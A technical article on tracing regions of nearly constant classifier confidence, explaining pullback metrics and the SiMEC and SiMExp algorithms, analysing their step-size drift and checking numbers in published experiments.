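# Finding the inputs a classifier treats with nearly the same confidence, and what such regions can and cannot explain

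## What region is being looked for

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Any given input usually lies in a region of inputs that receive almost the same probabilities, and the shape of that region shows which changes to the input affect the output. The study of such regions belongs partly to the geometry of neural networks and partly to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to give people usable reasons for a model's outputs.

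Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, state the task with a small example. A neural network takes a point in the plane and returns the probability that the point has some property. The output is 0.92 for one point, and the task is to find a region around that point where the output stays between 0.90 and 0.94.

### Terms

The input is a vector x of n numbers. For example, a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784. A classifier with m classes turns x into m numbers p₁(x), …, pₘ(x), which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The confidence in a class is the number the output layer assigns to it. This number need not equal the chance that the class is right. For example, a classifier can give its predicted class a confidence of 0.92 on each of 1,000 inputs and be right on only about 700 of them.

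The last layer of a typical network computes raw scores z₁, …, zₘ, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With two classes a single score z is enough, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The inverse of the sigmoid is the logit, which gives the log-odds ln(p/(1−p)) of a probability p. In networks with many classes, the raw scores zₖ are also called logits.

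The gradient ∇p of one class's probability is the vector of its n partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length |∇p| is the rate of that increase. The gradients of all m outputs, stacked as rows, form the Jacobian J. A small step v in the input changes the outputs by about Jv. A direction v is called a null direction if Jv = 0, which means the outputs do not change along it to first order.

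Let x₀ be the starting input, c its confidence in the class of interest, and ε a tolerance. The level set of x₀ contains every input with confidence exactly c. The confidence band is the interval from c − ε to c + ε, here 0.90 to 0.94. The preimage of the band is the set of all inputs whose confidence falls inside it. The band region is the connected piece of that preimage that contains x₀.

The region must be connected because a preimage can consist of several separate pieces. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, show this with the Ackley function, a bumpy surface on which one level set consists of four separate curves. Two inputs on different curves have exactly the same output, but the output changes along every path between them. In the band region, every input can be reached from x₀ by a path along which the confidence stays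 within the band. A picture of a different dog may also score 0.92, but that is no evidence about how far the first picture can change. Requiring connectedness also matches what an algorithm can find by following a path from x₀ in small steps, since it explores only the piece it starts in. The band joins some pieces that are separate at a single level. For example, two curves at 0.92 with a shallow dip to 0.91 between them belong to one band region, because a path across the dip stays above 0.90.

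### The linear case: a slab

Logistic regression has p(x) = σ(w·x + b), with a weight vector w and a constant b. The sigmoid is increasing, so p lies between 0.90 and 0.94 exactly when the logit w·x + b lies between ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197 and ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.752. Each value defines a hyperplane perpendicular to w, and the band region is the slab between them. A step of length t in the direction of w raises the logit by t|w|. The logit interval is 0.554 wide before rounding, so the slab has thickness 0.554/|w|. The starting input has a logit of 2.442, so it is 0.245/|w| from the lower face and 0.309/|w| from the upper one. It is closer to the lower face because the sigmoid flattens as it nears 1.

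With two features and w = (3, 4), |w| = 5 and the slab is 0.111 thick. The confidence stays in the band over a range of 0.185 if only the first feature varies, and 0.139 if only the second does. But raising the first by 4 while lowering the second by 3 doesn't change the confidence, so the slab is unlimited in that direction. Only the limits on meaningful inputs cut it off (for example, a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255). Separate ranges for the two features would miss this trade-off.

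### How thick the region is in general

The level sets of a neural network are curved, and no formula of this kind covers the whole region, but a first-order estimate works near the starting input. A step of length t along the gradient changes p by about t|∇p|, so the confidence stays in the band for steps up to about ε/|∇p| in either direction, and the region is about 2ε/|∇p| thick. For logistic regression, ∇p = p(1−p)w, which is 0.0736w at p = 0.92. The estimated thickness is then 0.543/|w|, two per cent below the true value. In a network the gradient varies from place to place, so the same region can be thin at x₀ and much thicker further along.

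The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes a lot across the band. With a starting confidence of 0.97 and the same ε of 0.02, the true slab is 1.651/|w| thick, but the estimate gives 1.375/|w|. If c + ε reaches 1, the slab has no upper face and its thickness is infinite, while the estimate remains finite. This happens in one of Benfenati and Marta's experiments, where they start from a point with confidence 99.9941% and set ε to 0.1. Dividing the width of the logit interval by the length of the logit's gradient instead removes part of the error. This version is exact for logistic regression, but it doesn't account for the curvature of the network itself.

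The formula divides by zero where ∇p = 0. Suppose the confidence peaks at x₀ and falls by kt²/2 at distance t. It then stays in the band out to t = √(2ε/k) on each side, so the width is proportional to √ε, and halving ε reduces the width by only about 30%. A very small gradient gives a very large estimate, which is reliable only if the gradient stays small over that whole distance.

### Three targets that are easy to confuse

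"Inputs that the classifier treats alike" can mean inputs with the same probability for one class, the same probability for each class, or the same predicted label. These three sets have different dimensions.

Fixing one class's probability at c imposes one equation on the n numbers that make up an input, and the inputs that satisfy it form a level set. Benfenati and Marta (2024) prove in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks III* that each connected piece of this set has dimension n − 1 once the critical points, where the gradient is zero, are removed. For the 784-pixel images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that dimension is 783. The probabilities of the other classes can vary within a level set. For example, an image with 0.92 on "4" and 0.07 on "9" can share a level set with one that has 0.92 on "4" and 0.07 on "7".

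Fixing the whole probability vector rules this out. Because the m probabilities sum to 1, fixing m − 1 of them also fixes the last, so there are m − 1 constraints. Wherever these are independent, the dimension is n − (m − 1). For ten digits it is 784 − 9 = 775. The 2024 paper gives 784 − 10 = 774, which treats all ten outputs as free. A remark in the 2021 paper corrects for the sum, and 775 is the right count for a softmax classifier. The difference hardly matters to an algorithm that can choose from hundreds of null directions. With two classes there is only one constraint, since fixing one probability fixes the other.

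Keeping only the predicted label requires one class to score higher than the rest. This condition is a set of inequalities, not an equation, so the result is a solid region of dimension n. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, call this region the class space. Its edge is part of the decision boundary, where the label changes. In the logistic example, the class space is the half-space w·x + b > 0. The starting input is 2.442/|w| from the boundary, about ten times its distance from the lower face of the slab, and the region extends without limit in the opposite direction.

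| What stays the same | Conditions | Dimension | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class's probability, exactly | 1 equation | n − 1 | 783 |
| All m probabilities, exactly | m − 1 equations | n − m + 1 | 775 |
| One class's probability, within the band | inequalities | n | 784 |
| The predicted label | inequalities | n | 784 |

The band region thus has the same dimension as the label region, but it can be far smaller. When c − ε is above one half, the band region lies wholly inside the label region, because no other class can have a higher confidence. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) show how far a label region can stretch in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. For each of six image classifiers, they took a thousand sets of four images with the same predicted label, joined each set by paths into a loop, and tried to fill the loop with a surface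 that never left the label region. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at the resolution tested, roughly half a grey level per pixel. The procedure did not hold the confidence steady, so the result is no evidence that a 0.90–0.94 region reaches from one photograph to another.

Benfenati and Marta, who originated the method, call a connected piece of a level set an equivalence class. By their definition, it contains only points with the same output, but the introduction to the 2021 paper blurs the distinction between output and label by saying that it contains "all the points classified with a particular label".

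### What the region is for

The most common way to explain a single prediction is to give each input feature an importance score. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the output with its value on some baseline input or set of inputs and divide the difference among the features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for reasonably rich classes of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting what happens when a feature changes. The output can be sensitive to a feature that scores zero, and a positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output. Part of the problem is that the baseline makes the scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input being explained. They recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating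 the model many times. A search for the band region fits that advice because it directly tests which changes leave the confidence nearly the same.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that produces a given different output. For example, a loan would have been approved if the applicant had had €500 more in savings. This change leads to a single point on the other side of the decision boundary, not a region of nearly equal confidence. A semi-factual explanation describes a change that leaves the output the same, as in "even if the applicant had had more savings, the answer would have been the same." Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of semi-factuals, and most methods proposed for finding them also return a single point.

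*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing what a whole region offers. In its example, a 22-year-old customer asks a bank for €4,000 to buy a car, and the model predicts moderate risk. The band is every default probability from 0.30 to 0.60, all of which count as moderate. The method looks for the largest box around the customer, with one range per feature, in which the prediction stays in the band. If only one feature varies, the loan can range from €2,127 to €8,424, or the customer's age from 19 to 75. When all the features may vary together, the ranges shrink to €4,000 to €5,389 and 19 to 22. The difference reflects how the features combine, which neither a list of importance scores nor a single counterfactual shows. The box also yields many "even if" statements, including a safety margin (a somewhat lower current-account balance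 would not push the customer into the high-risk class). An auditor can also check which customers the box leaves out, since a box that excluded men would suggest that the model treats men and women differently.

A box is only part of the band region. Labbaf and colleagues argue against using ranges for single features, with the example of a network that predicts the risk of heart attack. Its boundary depends on age and cholesterol jointly and follows a slanted line that no pair of ranges can match. The slab above has the same property.

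### Where the idea comes from

In 2017, Hauser and Ray described a network as a chain of maps between geometric spaces and used this description to carry a notion of distance from the outputs back to the inputs. They assumed that all the spaces have the same dimension, which is false for a network that turns 784 pixels into ten probabilities. Benfenati and Marta dropped that assumption. The pullback metric, JᵀJ, measures how far the output moves for a small step in the input. When the dimensions differ in this way, the metric is zero along the null directions, so distinct inputs can be at distance zero from each other. A set of inputs at mutual distance zero is an equivalence class.

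*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to deep neural networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2023), which contains the 0.92 example, turned this into two algorithms, one that stays on a level and one that moves between levels. It was first posted in December 2021 and appeared in *Neural Networks* in January 2023. Benfenati and Marta proposed using the algorithms to generate synthetic data, to study classifiers that small amounts of noise can mislead, and in medical imaging, for example to find how far a scan can be over- or underexposed before the diagnosis changes. But the search for a whole band covered only networks with two inputs and one output, and the theory required smooth activation functions. In 2024 they extended the method to outputs of any dimension, to convolutional and recurrent networks, and to activation functions with kinks. Later that year, *Unveiling Transformer Perception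 by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applied it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with images and text as inputs.

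## Following one level of constant confidence

To build the band region, an algorithm must first be able to trace a single level set. This requires finding the null directions at each point. Benfenati and Marta obtain these directions from the pullback metric.

### The pullback metric

Measure the distance between two outputs of a network f in the ordinary way, as the square root of the sum of squared differences. A small step v changes the output by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian, and the squared length of that change is

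|Jv|² = (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The pullback metric, the n-by-n matrix JᵀJ, thus gives each input step the length of the output change that the step causes.

An ordinary metric gives every nonzero step a positive length. The pullback metric cannot do this when there are more inputs than outputs, because J then has more columns than rows and Jv = 0 has nonzero solutions. These null directions are exactly the nonzero steps of length zero, and a metric that has them is called degenerate, or singular. Measuring distance between outputs differently would change the other lengths but not the null directions.

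Benfenati and Marta illustrate this with a linear function from three inputs to two outputs, x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃. The rows of J are (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 5), and the rows of JᵀJ are (10, 5, 17), (5, 5, 9) and (17, 9, 29). The null direction is (8, 1, −5), because 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 and 24 + 1 − 25 = 0. Raising the first input by 8 and the second by 1 while lowering the third by 5 changes neither output. Because the function is linear, a step of any length in this direction leaves both outputs unchanged, and the level set through any point is a straight line.

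A computer finds null directions by computing eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. A step of length 1 along an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ changes the output by √λ. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 2.15 and 41.85, so steps of length 1 along the corresponding eigenvectors change the output by 0, 1.47 and 6.47. (The eigenvector for 41.85 is proportional to (0.585, 0.324, 1); the paper prints its first entry with the wrong sign.) SiMEC follows the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, while SiMExp follows the others to reach new confidence levels.

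In a neural network J varies from point to point, so the null directions turn and the level sets curve. Along a path γ(s) the output changes at the rate Jγ′(s). If the velocity γ′(s) is a null direction at every point, this rate is zero and the output stays constant along the path. Tracing a level set therefore means solving a differential equation in which the velocity at each point is a null vector of the metric. Benfenati and Marta give an example with two inputs x and y, where the metric has rows (x², x) and (x, 1). Its null direction is (1, −x), so the paths that follow it have slope −x and are the parabolas on which y + x²/2 is constant.

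### With one output, null means perpendicular to the gradient

If the only output is the confidence in one class, J is the single row ∇fᵀ. The metric is then ∇f∇fᵀ, and multiplying it by v gives ∇f times the number ∇f·v, which is zero exactly when v is perpendicular to the gradient. The gradient is the one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, |∇f|², and all n − 1 directions perpendicular to it have eigenvalue zero. In the parabola example, f = x²/2 + y, so ∇f = (x, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, −x).

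For one output, the pullback metric adds nothing to the familiar fact that a contour line on a map runs at right angles to the steepest slope. With two inputs, rotating the gradient by a quarter turn gives the null direction (−∂f/∂y, ∂f/∂x), so an algorithm doesn't need to compute eigenvectors. The metric is more useful with several outputs, because a null direction must then be perpendicular to all of their gradients.

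The confidence p = σ(z) and the logit z have the same null directions, because ∇p = p(1−p)∇z and the two gradients are therefore parallel. The non-zero eigenvalue for p is (p(1−p))² times the one for z. This factor is 0.0054 at a confidence of 0.92 and about 3.5·10⁻⁹ at 0.999941, the starting confidence in one of Benfenati and Marta's experiments. A program that treats every very small eigenvalue as zero could then mistake the gradient for a null direction. Tracing a level of the logit gives the same curve and avoids this risk.

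### The SiMEC algorithm

The first version of SiMEC is for networks with one output fewer than inputs, such as two inputs and one output. There each point has a single null direction, apart from its sign, and the level set is a curve. (In higher dimensions the algorithm has to choose among many null directions, and later versions pick one at random.) The user sets a starting point p₀, an initial direction v₀, a step size δ and a number of steps. The algorithm then repeats five operations:

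1. Compute the pullback metric at the current point pₖ. The chain rule gives J as a product of the Jacobians of the layers.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the metric and take the one whose eigenvalue is zero, w₀.
3. If w₀ points backwards, which means that its dot product with the previous direction vₖ₋₁ is negative, reverse it. The result is vₖ.
4. Move to the new point pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + δvₖ.
5. Add the contribution of the new segment to a running total, the energy, which is meant to measure the error.

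The third operation is necessary because w₀ and −w₀ are equally valid eigenvectors, and a numerical routine may return either. Suppose the level set is a circle and the routine always returns the vector whose first entry is positive. A walk over the top of the circle would get stuck at the rightmost point, where it can continue only by moving left. The sign test prevents this as long as the curve turns by less than 90 degrees per step. With two inputs and one output, the test is unnecessary because rotating the gradient by a quarter turn gives a direction with a consistent sign.

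The first direction is still arbitrary. *How to use the example code*, a page of the paper's accompanying documentation, advises running the algorithm twice, once in each direction. The second run matters when the level set is an open curve, because a single run covers only the part on one side of the starting point.

An open curve can also leave the region that contains the training data. Benfenati and Marta trained a network on exp(x² + y − 2), whose level sets are parabolas, and ran SiMEC for 15,000 steps in each direction with δ = 10⁻⁵. Inside the training region, the curve followed the true parabola. In a run of 600,000 steps that continued past the edge, the curve soon left the parabola because the network had learned nothing about the function there. They therefore suggest either stopping at the edge or projecting each point back into the permitted region, although the projection changes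 the output because it does not follow a null direction.

### Tracing a circle

The clearest test of the algorithm uses the function exp(x² + y² − 2), whose level sets are circles around the origin. Benfenati and Marta trained a network with two hidden layers of five units to reproduce this function on the square where x and y range from −1 to 1, and reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵. They then traced the level set through the point (0.25, 0.25). The true level set is a circle with radius √0.125 ≈ 0.354 and circumference 2.22.

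With δ = 2·10⁻⁶ and 1.5 million steps, the walk covers a length of 3, or about one and a third times round the circle. The network's output was 0.154072 to six decimals at every point, and the plotted curve lay on the circle. The exact function has the value 0.153355 there, and the difference is the network's own error. A badly trained network gave an egg-shaped curve. For a network that predicts the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume, the traced curve lay close to the isotherm given by the gas law.

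With δ = 0.05 and 150 steps, the curve was accurate for the first few steps and then degenerated. Benfenati and Marta explain that each step ends slightly off the level curve, so the next step follows the null direction of a different level curve. They report that smaller values of δ give better curves, but they don't calculate the size of the error.

### How far the walk drifts

On a circle the error has an exact formula. At a point p the gradient is parallel to p, so the null direction v is perpendicular to p. After a step of length δ, the squared distance from the origin is

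|p + δv|² = |p|² + 2δ(p·v) + δ² = r² + δ².

Each step adds δ² to r² wherever it starts, so K steps add Kδ². For the coarse walk that is 150 · 0.0025 = 0.375, which takes r² from 0.125 to 0.5 and doubles the radius. The path spirals outward and never closes. It completes its first turn after about 55 steps, at a radius of 0.51. The output of the exact function rises by 45%, from 0.153 to 0.223. For the fine walk, 1.5 million steps add only 6·10⁻⁶ to r², and the output rises by less than 10⁻⁶, which agrees with the six unchanged decimals in the experiment.

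If the output had to stay within 0.02 of its starting value, in the band from 0.90 to 0.94, the coarse walk would have left the band at its 50th step, before completing one lap of the circle.

For other functions the second-order Taylor expansion gives an approximate version of the formula. A step along a null direction v changes the output by

f(p + δv) − f(p) ≈ δ∇f·v + ½δ²vᵀHv,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term vanishes because v is null. The second is the drift, and it depends on how sharply the level curve bends. If the curve has radius of curvature R, each step ends about δ²/(2R) away from it. A path of length L takes L/δ steps, so the total is about Lδ/(2R) if the curve keeps bending the same way. A straight level set produces no drift. On a closed convex curve every step ends on the outside, so the errors cannot cancel.

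The total drift is proportional to δ, so reducing it a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many steps. This is the well-known weakness of Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation, in which each step follows the direction found at its starting point. Very short steps also require precise arithmetic. According to the front page of the code's documentation, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks*, single-precision numbers are not accurate enough for SiMEC. Near 0.25 such numbers are 3·10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding can alter each coordinate of a step of 2·10⁻⁶ by about 1%.

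The version of SiMEC for transformers uses a default step size that ignores how the level set bends. Benfenati and colleagues name Euler's method and recommend a small step size δ, but their default is 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the metric. With one output, this equals 1/|∇f|. At the starting point of the circle example, |∇f| is 0.108, so the default step would be 9.2 long, 26 times the circle's radius. Benfenati and colleagues justify the default by the theorem that guarantees solutions to differential equations, and set δ to the inverse of the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change. But the step size needed to stay near a level set depends on how fast the null direction turns. Multiplying the output by 100 makes the default step 100 times shorter without moving any level set. A user of this default should check the output along the path.

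### Why the energy misses the drift

Benfenati and Marta propose using the energy of a path to check the accumulated error. The energy is the integral of γ′ᵀJᵀJγ′, the squared speed at which the output changes, so it is zero for a path that stays on one level. They prefer it to the path's length under the pullback metric because computing the length requires a square root, and rounding can make the number under the root slightly negative.

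The definition is sound, but the result depends on where along each segment the program evaluates the metric. For each segment, the pseudocode computes the metric only at pₖ, takes a null eigenvector vₖ of that metric, makes the step, and adds the segment's contribution to the energy. If the contribution uses the metric at pₖ, it is proportional to vₖᵀJᵀJvₖ, which is zero by the choice of vₖ. The energy would then be close to zero for any step size, so even the coarse walk, whose output rose by 45%, would pass the test.

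The published figures fit this reading. Benfenati and Marta report an energy of 1.0·10⁻²¹ for the fine walk. If the program instead evaluated the metric at the end of each step, the exact function would give ∇f·v = 2fδ there, so the squared rate of change would be 4f²δ². The pseudocode does not specify how to weight a segment. Multiplying by δ² gives a smaller total than the other natural choices, but 1.5 million steps would still add up to 2.3·10⁻¹⁸, more than two thousand times the reported energy. Rounding error is a more likely source of that energy.

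The code's documentation also suggests this, though it doesn't define the energy. According to *neural_network Class Reference*, the basic SiMEC function takes an output file name, the number of steps, the step size, a direction switch and the starting point. The user cannot set a tolerance for the change in output, and the description mentions no correction.

Evaluating the metric at the midpoint of each segment would fix the measure. On the circle, the rate of change at the midpoint is about fδ, and multiplying it by the length δ gives fδ², which is the rise in output over that segment to leading order. But comparing f(pₖ) with f(p₀) directly is simpler. It takes one evaluation of the network and no derivatives, and the result is in the same units as the tolerance ε. Benfenati and Marta did compute the outputs along the fine walk, and the output's constant value of 0.154072 is much better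 evidence for their curve than the energy is.

### Correcting each step

An algorithm that knows f(pₖ) can also remove the drift. If x has the output f(x) instead of the target c, a first-order estimate gives the shortest step back to the level:

x ← x − (f(x) − c) ∇f / |∇f|².

The step runs along the gradient, and its length is the error in the output divided by the slope. This is Newton's method for the equation f(x) = c, adapted to a function with many inputs. In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) use it to place points on the decision boundaries of classifiers during training, so that training can push those boundaries away from the data. They prove that for a linear function one such step is an orthogonal projection onto the level set. They credit the formula for one output to DeepFool, an earlier method for finding small changes that make a classifier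 err. With several outputs, the pseudo-inverse of the Jacobian J replaces ∇f/|∇f|².

In the coarse walk, the first step takes r² from 0.125 to 0.1275. One Newton correction brings it back to 0.125015, which removes more than 99% of the error. If each of the 150 steps ends with one correction, the remaining error settles at about 1.6·10⁻⁵, because each correction reduces the whole distance from the level, including error left by earlier steps. A second correction per step reduces the error to less than 10⁻⁹. The table gives the results for the exact function.

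| Walk | Steps | Final r² | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True level | – | 0.125 | 0.153355 |
| δ = 2·10⁻⁶, no correction | 1,500,000 | 0.125006 | 0.153356 |
| δ = 0.05, no correction | 150 | 0.500000 | 0.223130 |
| δ = 0.05, one correction per step | 150 | 0.125016 | 0.153357 |
| δ = 0.05, two corrections per step | 150 | 0.125000 | 0.153355 |

With one correction per step, the coarse walk is nearly as accurate as the fine one. Each step needs two gradients, one for the null direction and one for the correction, so the walk takes 300 gradients instead of 1.5 million. The step size still determines how closely the straight segments follow the curve. Halfway between two corrected points, the output is about 0.0001 too low because the segment passes inside the circle.

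Atzmon and colleagues run 10 to 20 iterations of Newton's method for each point and warn that it does not always reach the level, and that the point it finds can be far from where it started. Their starting points are random or come from the data, whereas a tracing algorithm starts each correction only about δ²/(2R) from the level, where the linear estimate is usually good. The correction can still fail where the gradient is almost zero, because the formula divides by the square of its length. Where two pieces of a level set come close together, a correction could also move the walk onto the other piece. Every output would still be right, but the new points might not be connected to the starting input. A correction much longer than expected is a warning sign of either problem, and the algorithm can respond by going back and halving δ.

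The correction also helps when pixels reach the limits of their permitted range. When the algorithm holds a pixel at 255, the output changes slightly. A Newton step that uses only the gradient entries of the other pixels brings the output back to c without moving that pixel.

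## Stepping across levels to fill the band

An accurate trace covers a single level, such as the inputs with confidence 0.92 that connect to the starting input. The band from 0.90 to 0.94 contains infinitely many levels, so an algorithm can trace only some of them. Benfenati and Marta select these by stepping from one level to another and starting a new trace after each step.

### Moving to another level

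The SiMExp algorithm crosses levels by performing the same operations as SiMEC, but it follows a non-null eigenvector, which lies along the gradient when there is one output. Each step of length δ therefore moves in the direction of steepest ascent or descent and changes the output by about δ|∇f|.

The sign test from SiMEC also lets the walk cross a peak. Past the top, the gradient points back toward where the walk came from, but the test reverses the direction, so the walk continues down the far side.

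Small errors do less harm when crossing levels than when tracing one, because a trace must stay on its level while a crossing can take any path. Benfenati and colleagues give this reason for allowing SiMExp longer steps than SiMEC. In a narrow band, the steps must still be much shorter than the band's thickness. The slab around 0.92 with w = (3, 4) is 0.111 thick, so a single step of 0.2 along the gradient leaves it. In a neural network, a long step could also land in a separate region with similar confidence.

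Later versions of SiMExp do not look for a band. The 2024 version by Benfenati and Marta, which handles several outputs, follows a random combination of the non-null directions at each step, stops after a fixed number of steps and can return to levels it has already visited. The transformer version also takes a fixed number of random steps. Both are suited to finding inputs with different probabilities. With one output, a random combination is a random choice between raising and lowering the output, so a million steps typically move it about as far as a thousand steps in one direction. To fill a band, a user has to restore the fixed direction and the test on the output.

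### The combined procedure

The 2021 procedure has two tolerances. The half-width ε sets the edges of the band, and a much smaller tolerance ε̃ sets how far the output moves between one trace and the next. The intended procedure is as follows:

1. Trace the level of the current point with SiMEC and store the points.
2. Walk across the levels with SiMExp until the output has changed by ε̃.
3. If the new point is still inside the band and the permitted input range, return to the first step.
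4. Otherwise go back to the starting input and repeat the process in the opposite direction.

In the 0.92 example, ε̃ = 0.005 gives nine traces, at 0.90, 0.905 and so on up to 0.94. For logistic regression with w = (3, 4), these are parallel lines. The lines at 0.90 and 0.905 are 0.011 apart, while those at 0.935 and 0.94 are 0.017 apart, because the sigmoid flattens as it nears 1. With δ = 0.001, moving up from 0.92 to 0.925 takes 14 steps.

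The published pseudocode has the stopping condition the wrong way round. Its loops repeat "until" the output is within the tolerance of its starting value, which is already true after one short step. A program that followed it literally would trace the starting level and stop after one step in each direction. The published plots show whole bands, so the program behind them must continue until the output is outside the tolerance.

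The pseudocode calls SiMEC once per level, which covers only one side of an open curve. It also checks only the first point of each trace, so if the trace drifts, later points outside the band can still enter the result. Evaluating the network at each point before storing it prevents this.

The pseudocode uses the same δ for tracing and crossing, but the program has separate settings. The example in *How to use the example code* sets 10⁻³ for tracing (SiMEC) and 5·10⁻⁶ for crossing (SiMExp). If both are step lengths, they are the wrong way round, because tracing needs the shorter steps to limit error. But the guide also describes the SiMExp setting as the maximum distance from the starting point, so it's unclear whether that setting is a step length.

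### A disc where the paper reports a ring

Benfenati and Marta first test the procedure on the network they trained to reproduce exp(x² + y² − 2). They start from (0.2, 0.2), where the network's output is 0.147957, and set ε to 0.05. They describe the result as an annulus, the ring between two concentric circles, and plot its true boundaries as red circles.

The exact function gives a different shape, a full disc of radius 0.617. Its value at distance r from the origin is exp(r² − 2), so it equals c on the circle where r² = 2 + ln c. The upper edge of the band, 0.197957, gives r² = 0.380 and a radius of 0.617. The lower edge, 0.097957, gives r² = −0.323, so there is no inner circle. The function's smallest value, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 at the origin, is well inside the band, so the disc has no hole.

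The procedure should find this disc. The inward walk from (0.2, 0.2) reaches the origin without leaving the band, then uses the sign test to continue out to radius 0.617 on the far side. The region has a hole only if the lower edge of the band is above 0.135, which requires ε < 0.0126. With ε = 0.005, for example, the region is a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.234 and 0.350.

So the printed ε can't produce a plot with two boundary circles, and the simplest explanation is a missing zero. The experiment is still evidence that the procedure can fill a ring, but a new implementation tested with the printed settings should produce a disc.

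Benfenati and Marta also compare two step sizes. With δ = 10⁻⁴ the points match the ring closely, while with δ = 10⁻³ they spread beyond it. Drift along the traces would produce an error in this direction. At radius 0.35, one lap with δ = 10⁻³ adds 0.0022 to r², which increases the radius by 0.003 and would hardly show in a plot. Ten laps would increase the radius to 0.38.

The numbers in their gas example are also inconsistent. The procedure starts at a volume of 0.03 m³ and a pressure of 1.75·10⁵ Pa, with ε = 0.03 on a rescaled temperature. The paper gives the band as 528 to 628.9 K, but by the gas law the starting point is at 631.4 K, just outside it. The rescaling maps a range of about 1,503 K onto [0, 1], so an ε of 0.03 is 45 K, and the band around the starting point should run from about 586 to 677 K. Benfenati and Marta report that the traced set matches the region between the two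 printed isotherms well near the starting point and less well towards the edge of the data. This agreement is hard to interpret when the starting point is outside the region. Computing the edges of the band from the network's own output at the starting input avoids the problem.

### Two classes separated by a sine curve

The most informative experiment uses a classifier with two inputs. Benfenati and Marta sampled points with x between −π and π and y between −1 and 1, and labelled them red if y ≥ sin x and blue otherwise. Their network had three hidden layers of five units each, used sigmoid activations throughout, and output the probability of red. After 20,000 rounds of training, the loss was 0.0007.

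They then looked for all the points with a probability of red above 90%. They started from (0, 0.5), which the network classified as red with 99.9941% confidence, and set ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The band therefore runs from 0.899941 to 1 and has no upper face. (The paper gives the starting point as (0, 1) in one place, but as (0, 0.5) everywhere else.)

The result covered the red region well, except for an area in the upper part of the plot, between x = 0.2 and x = 2.2, which stayed empty.

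The gap arises because the procedure crosses the levels along a single path. The path runs upwards from (0, 0.5) and stops at y = 1, the edge of the data, while still inside the band. The level curves that fill the empty area would meet the path only if it continued above y = 1, so the procedure never starts a trace on them. If the confidence keeps rising in that direction, these curves all have confidences above 99.9941%, and the procedure has missed some of the inputs with the highest confidence.

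Such a gap can occur even when the levels are flat. One example is logistic regression with w = (3, 4) on the square where both inputs run from 0 to 1, with a band that has no upper face. The confidence depends only on 3x + 4y, which is 2.3 at the starting point (0.1, 0.5) and 7 at the corner (1, 1). The path along the gradient reaches the top edge at (0.475, 1), where the sum is 5.425. The levels between 5.425 and 7 form a triangle in the top right corner that covers 10% of the square. The procedure misses the whole triangle, even though every point in it is in the band and connects to the starting point inside the square.

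Benfenati and Marta describe two repairs and tried the first, letting the path continue to y = 1.5. The path then reached the missing levels, and the traces from there came back down into the empty area. However, the path also passes through inputs unlike any in the training data, where the network's output has no clear meaning.

Their other suggestion is to start from a different point on the same level. In the logistic example, the path from (0.436, 0.248) runs straight to the corner and meets every level on the way. The path from (0.7, 0.05), also on the starting level, leaves through the right-hand side at a sum of 4.8 and misses even more levels than the original path. One extra start may therefore not be enough. It is safer to start paths at regular intervals along the starting level and to skip any trace that would repeat an earlier one.

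The first repair can also change which region the procedure finds. The sine curve touches y = 1 at x = π/2, so a network that followed the labels exactly would have two red areas below that line, one on each side of the peak. Any path between them would have to go above y = 1. If inputs there are impossible, the two areas are separate regions, and the procedure would be wrong to join them. Adding starting points inside the rectangle does not have this effect.

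In a last experiment, Benfenati and Marta used the procedure to find the decision boundary. They started from (0, −0.01499), where the probability of red is 0.50382, and again set ε to 0.1. The points with probabilities between 0.40382 and 0.60382 formed a curve close to y = sin x.

Strictly, this set is a thin strip. The logit is 0.015 at one starting point, (0, −0.01499), and 9.74 at the other, (0, 0.5), so it rises by about 19 per unit of y on average. The band is 0.81 wide in logits, so the strip is about 0.04 thick at x = 0 if the slope is constant. The path can cross such a thin strip long before it reaches the edge of the rectangle, so the problem that left the gap in the first experiment doesn't arise.

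### Stopping or projecting at the edge

Benfenati and Marta leave the choice between stopping and projecting to the user. Its costs differ for traces and for crossings.

A trace that stops where the level curve first leaves the range stays accurate but can be incomplete, because the curve may return elsewhere. This could happen in the sine experiment near x = π/2, where a curve slightly above the decision boundary would pass over the top of the rectangle and re-enter it on the other side.

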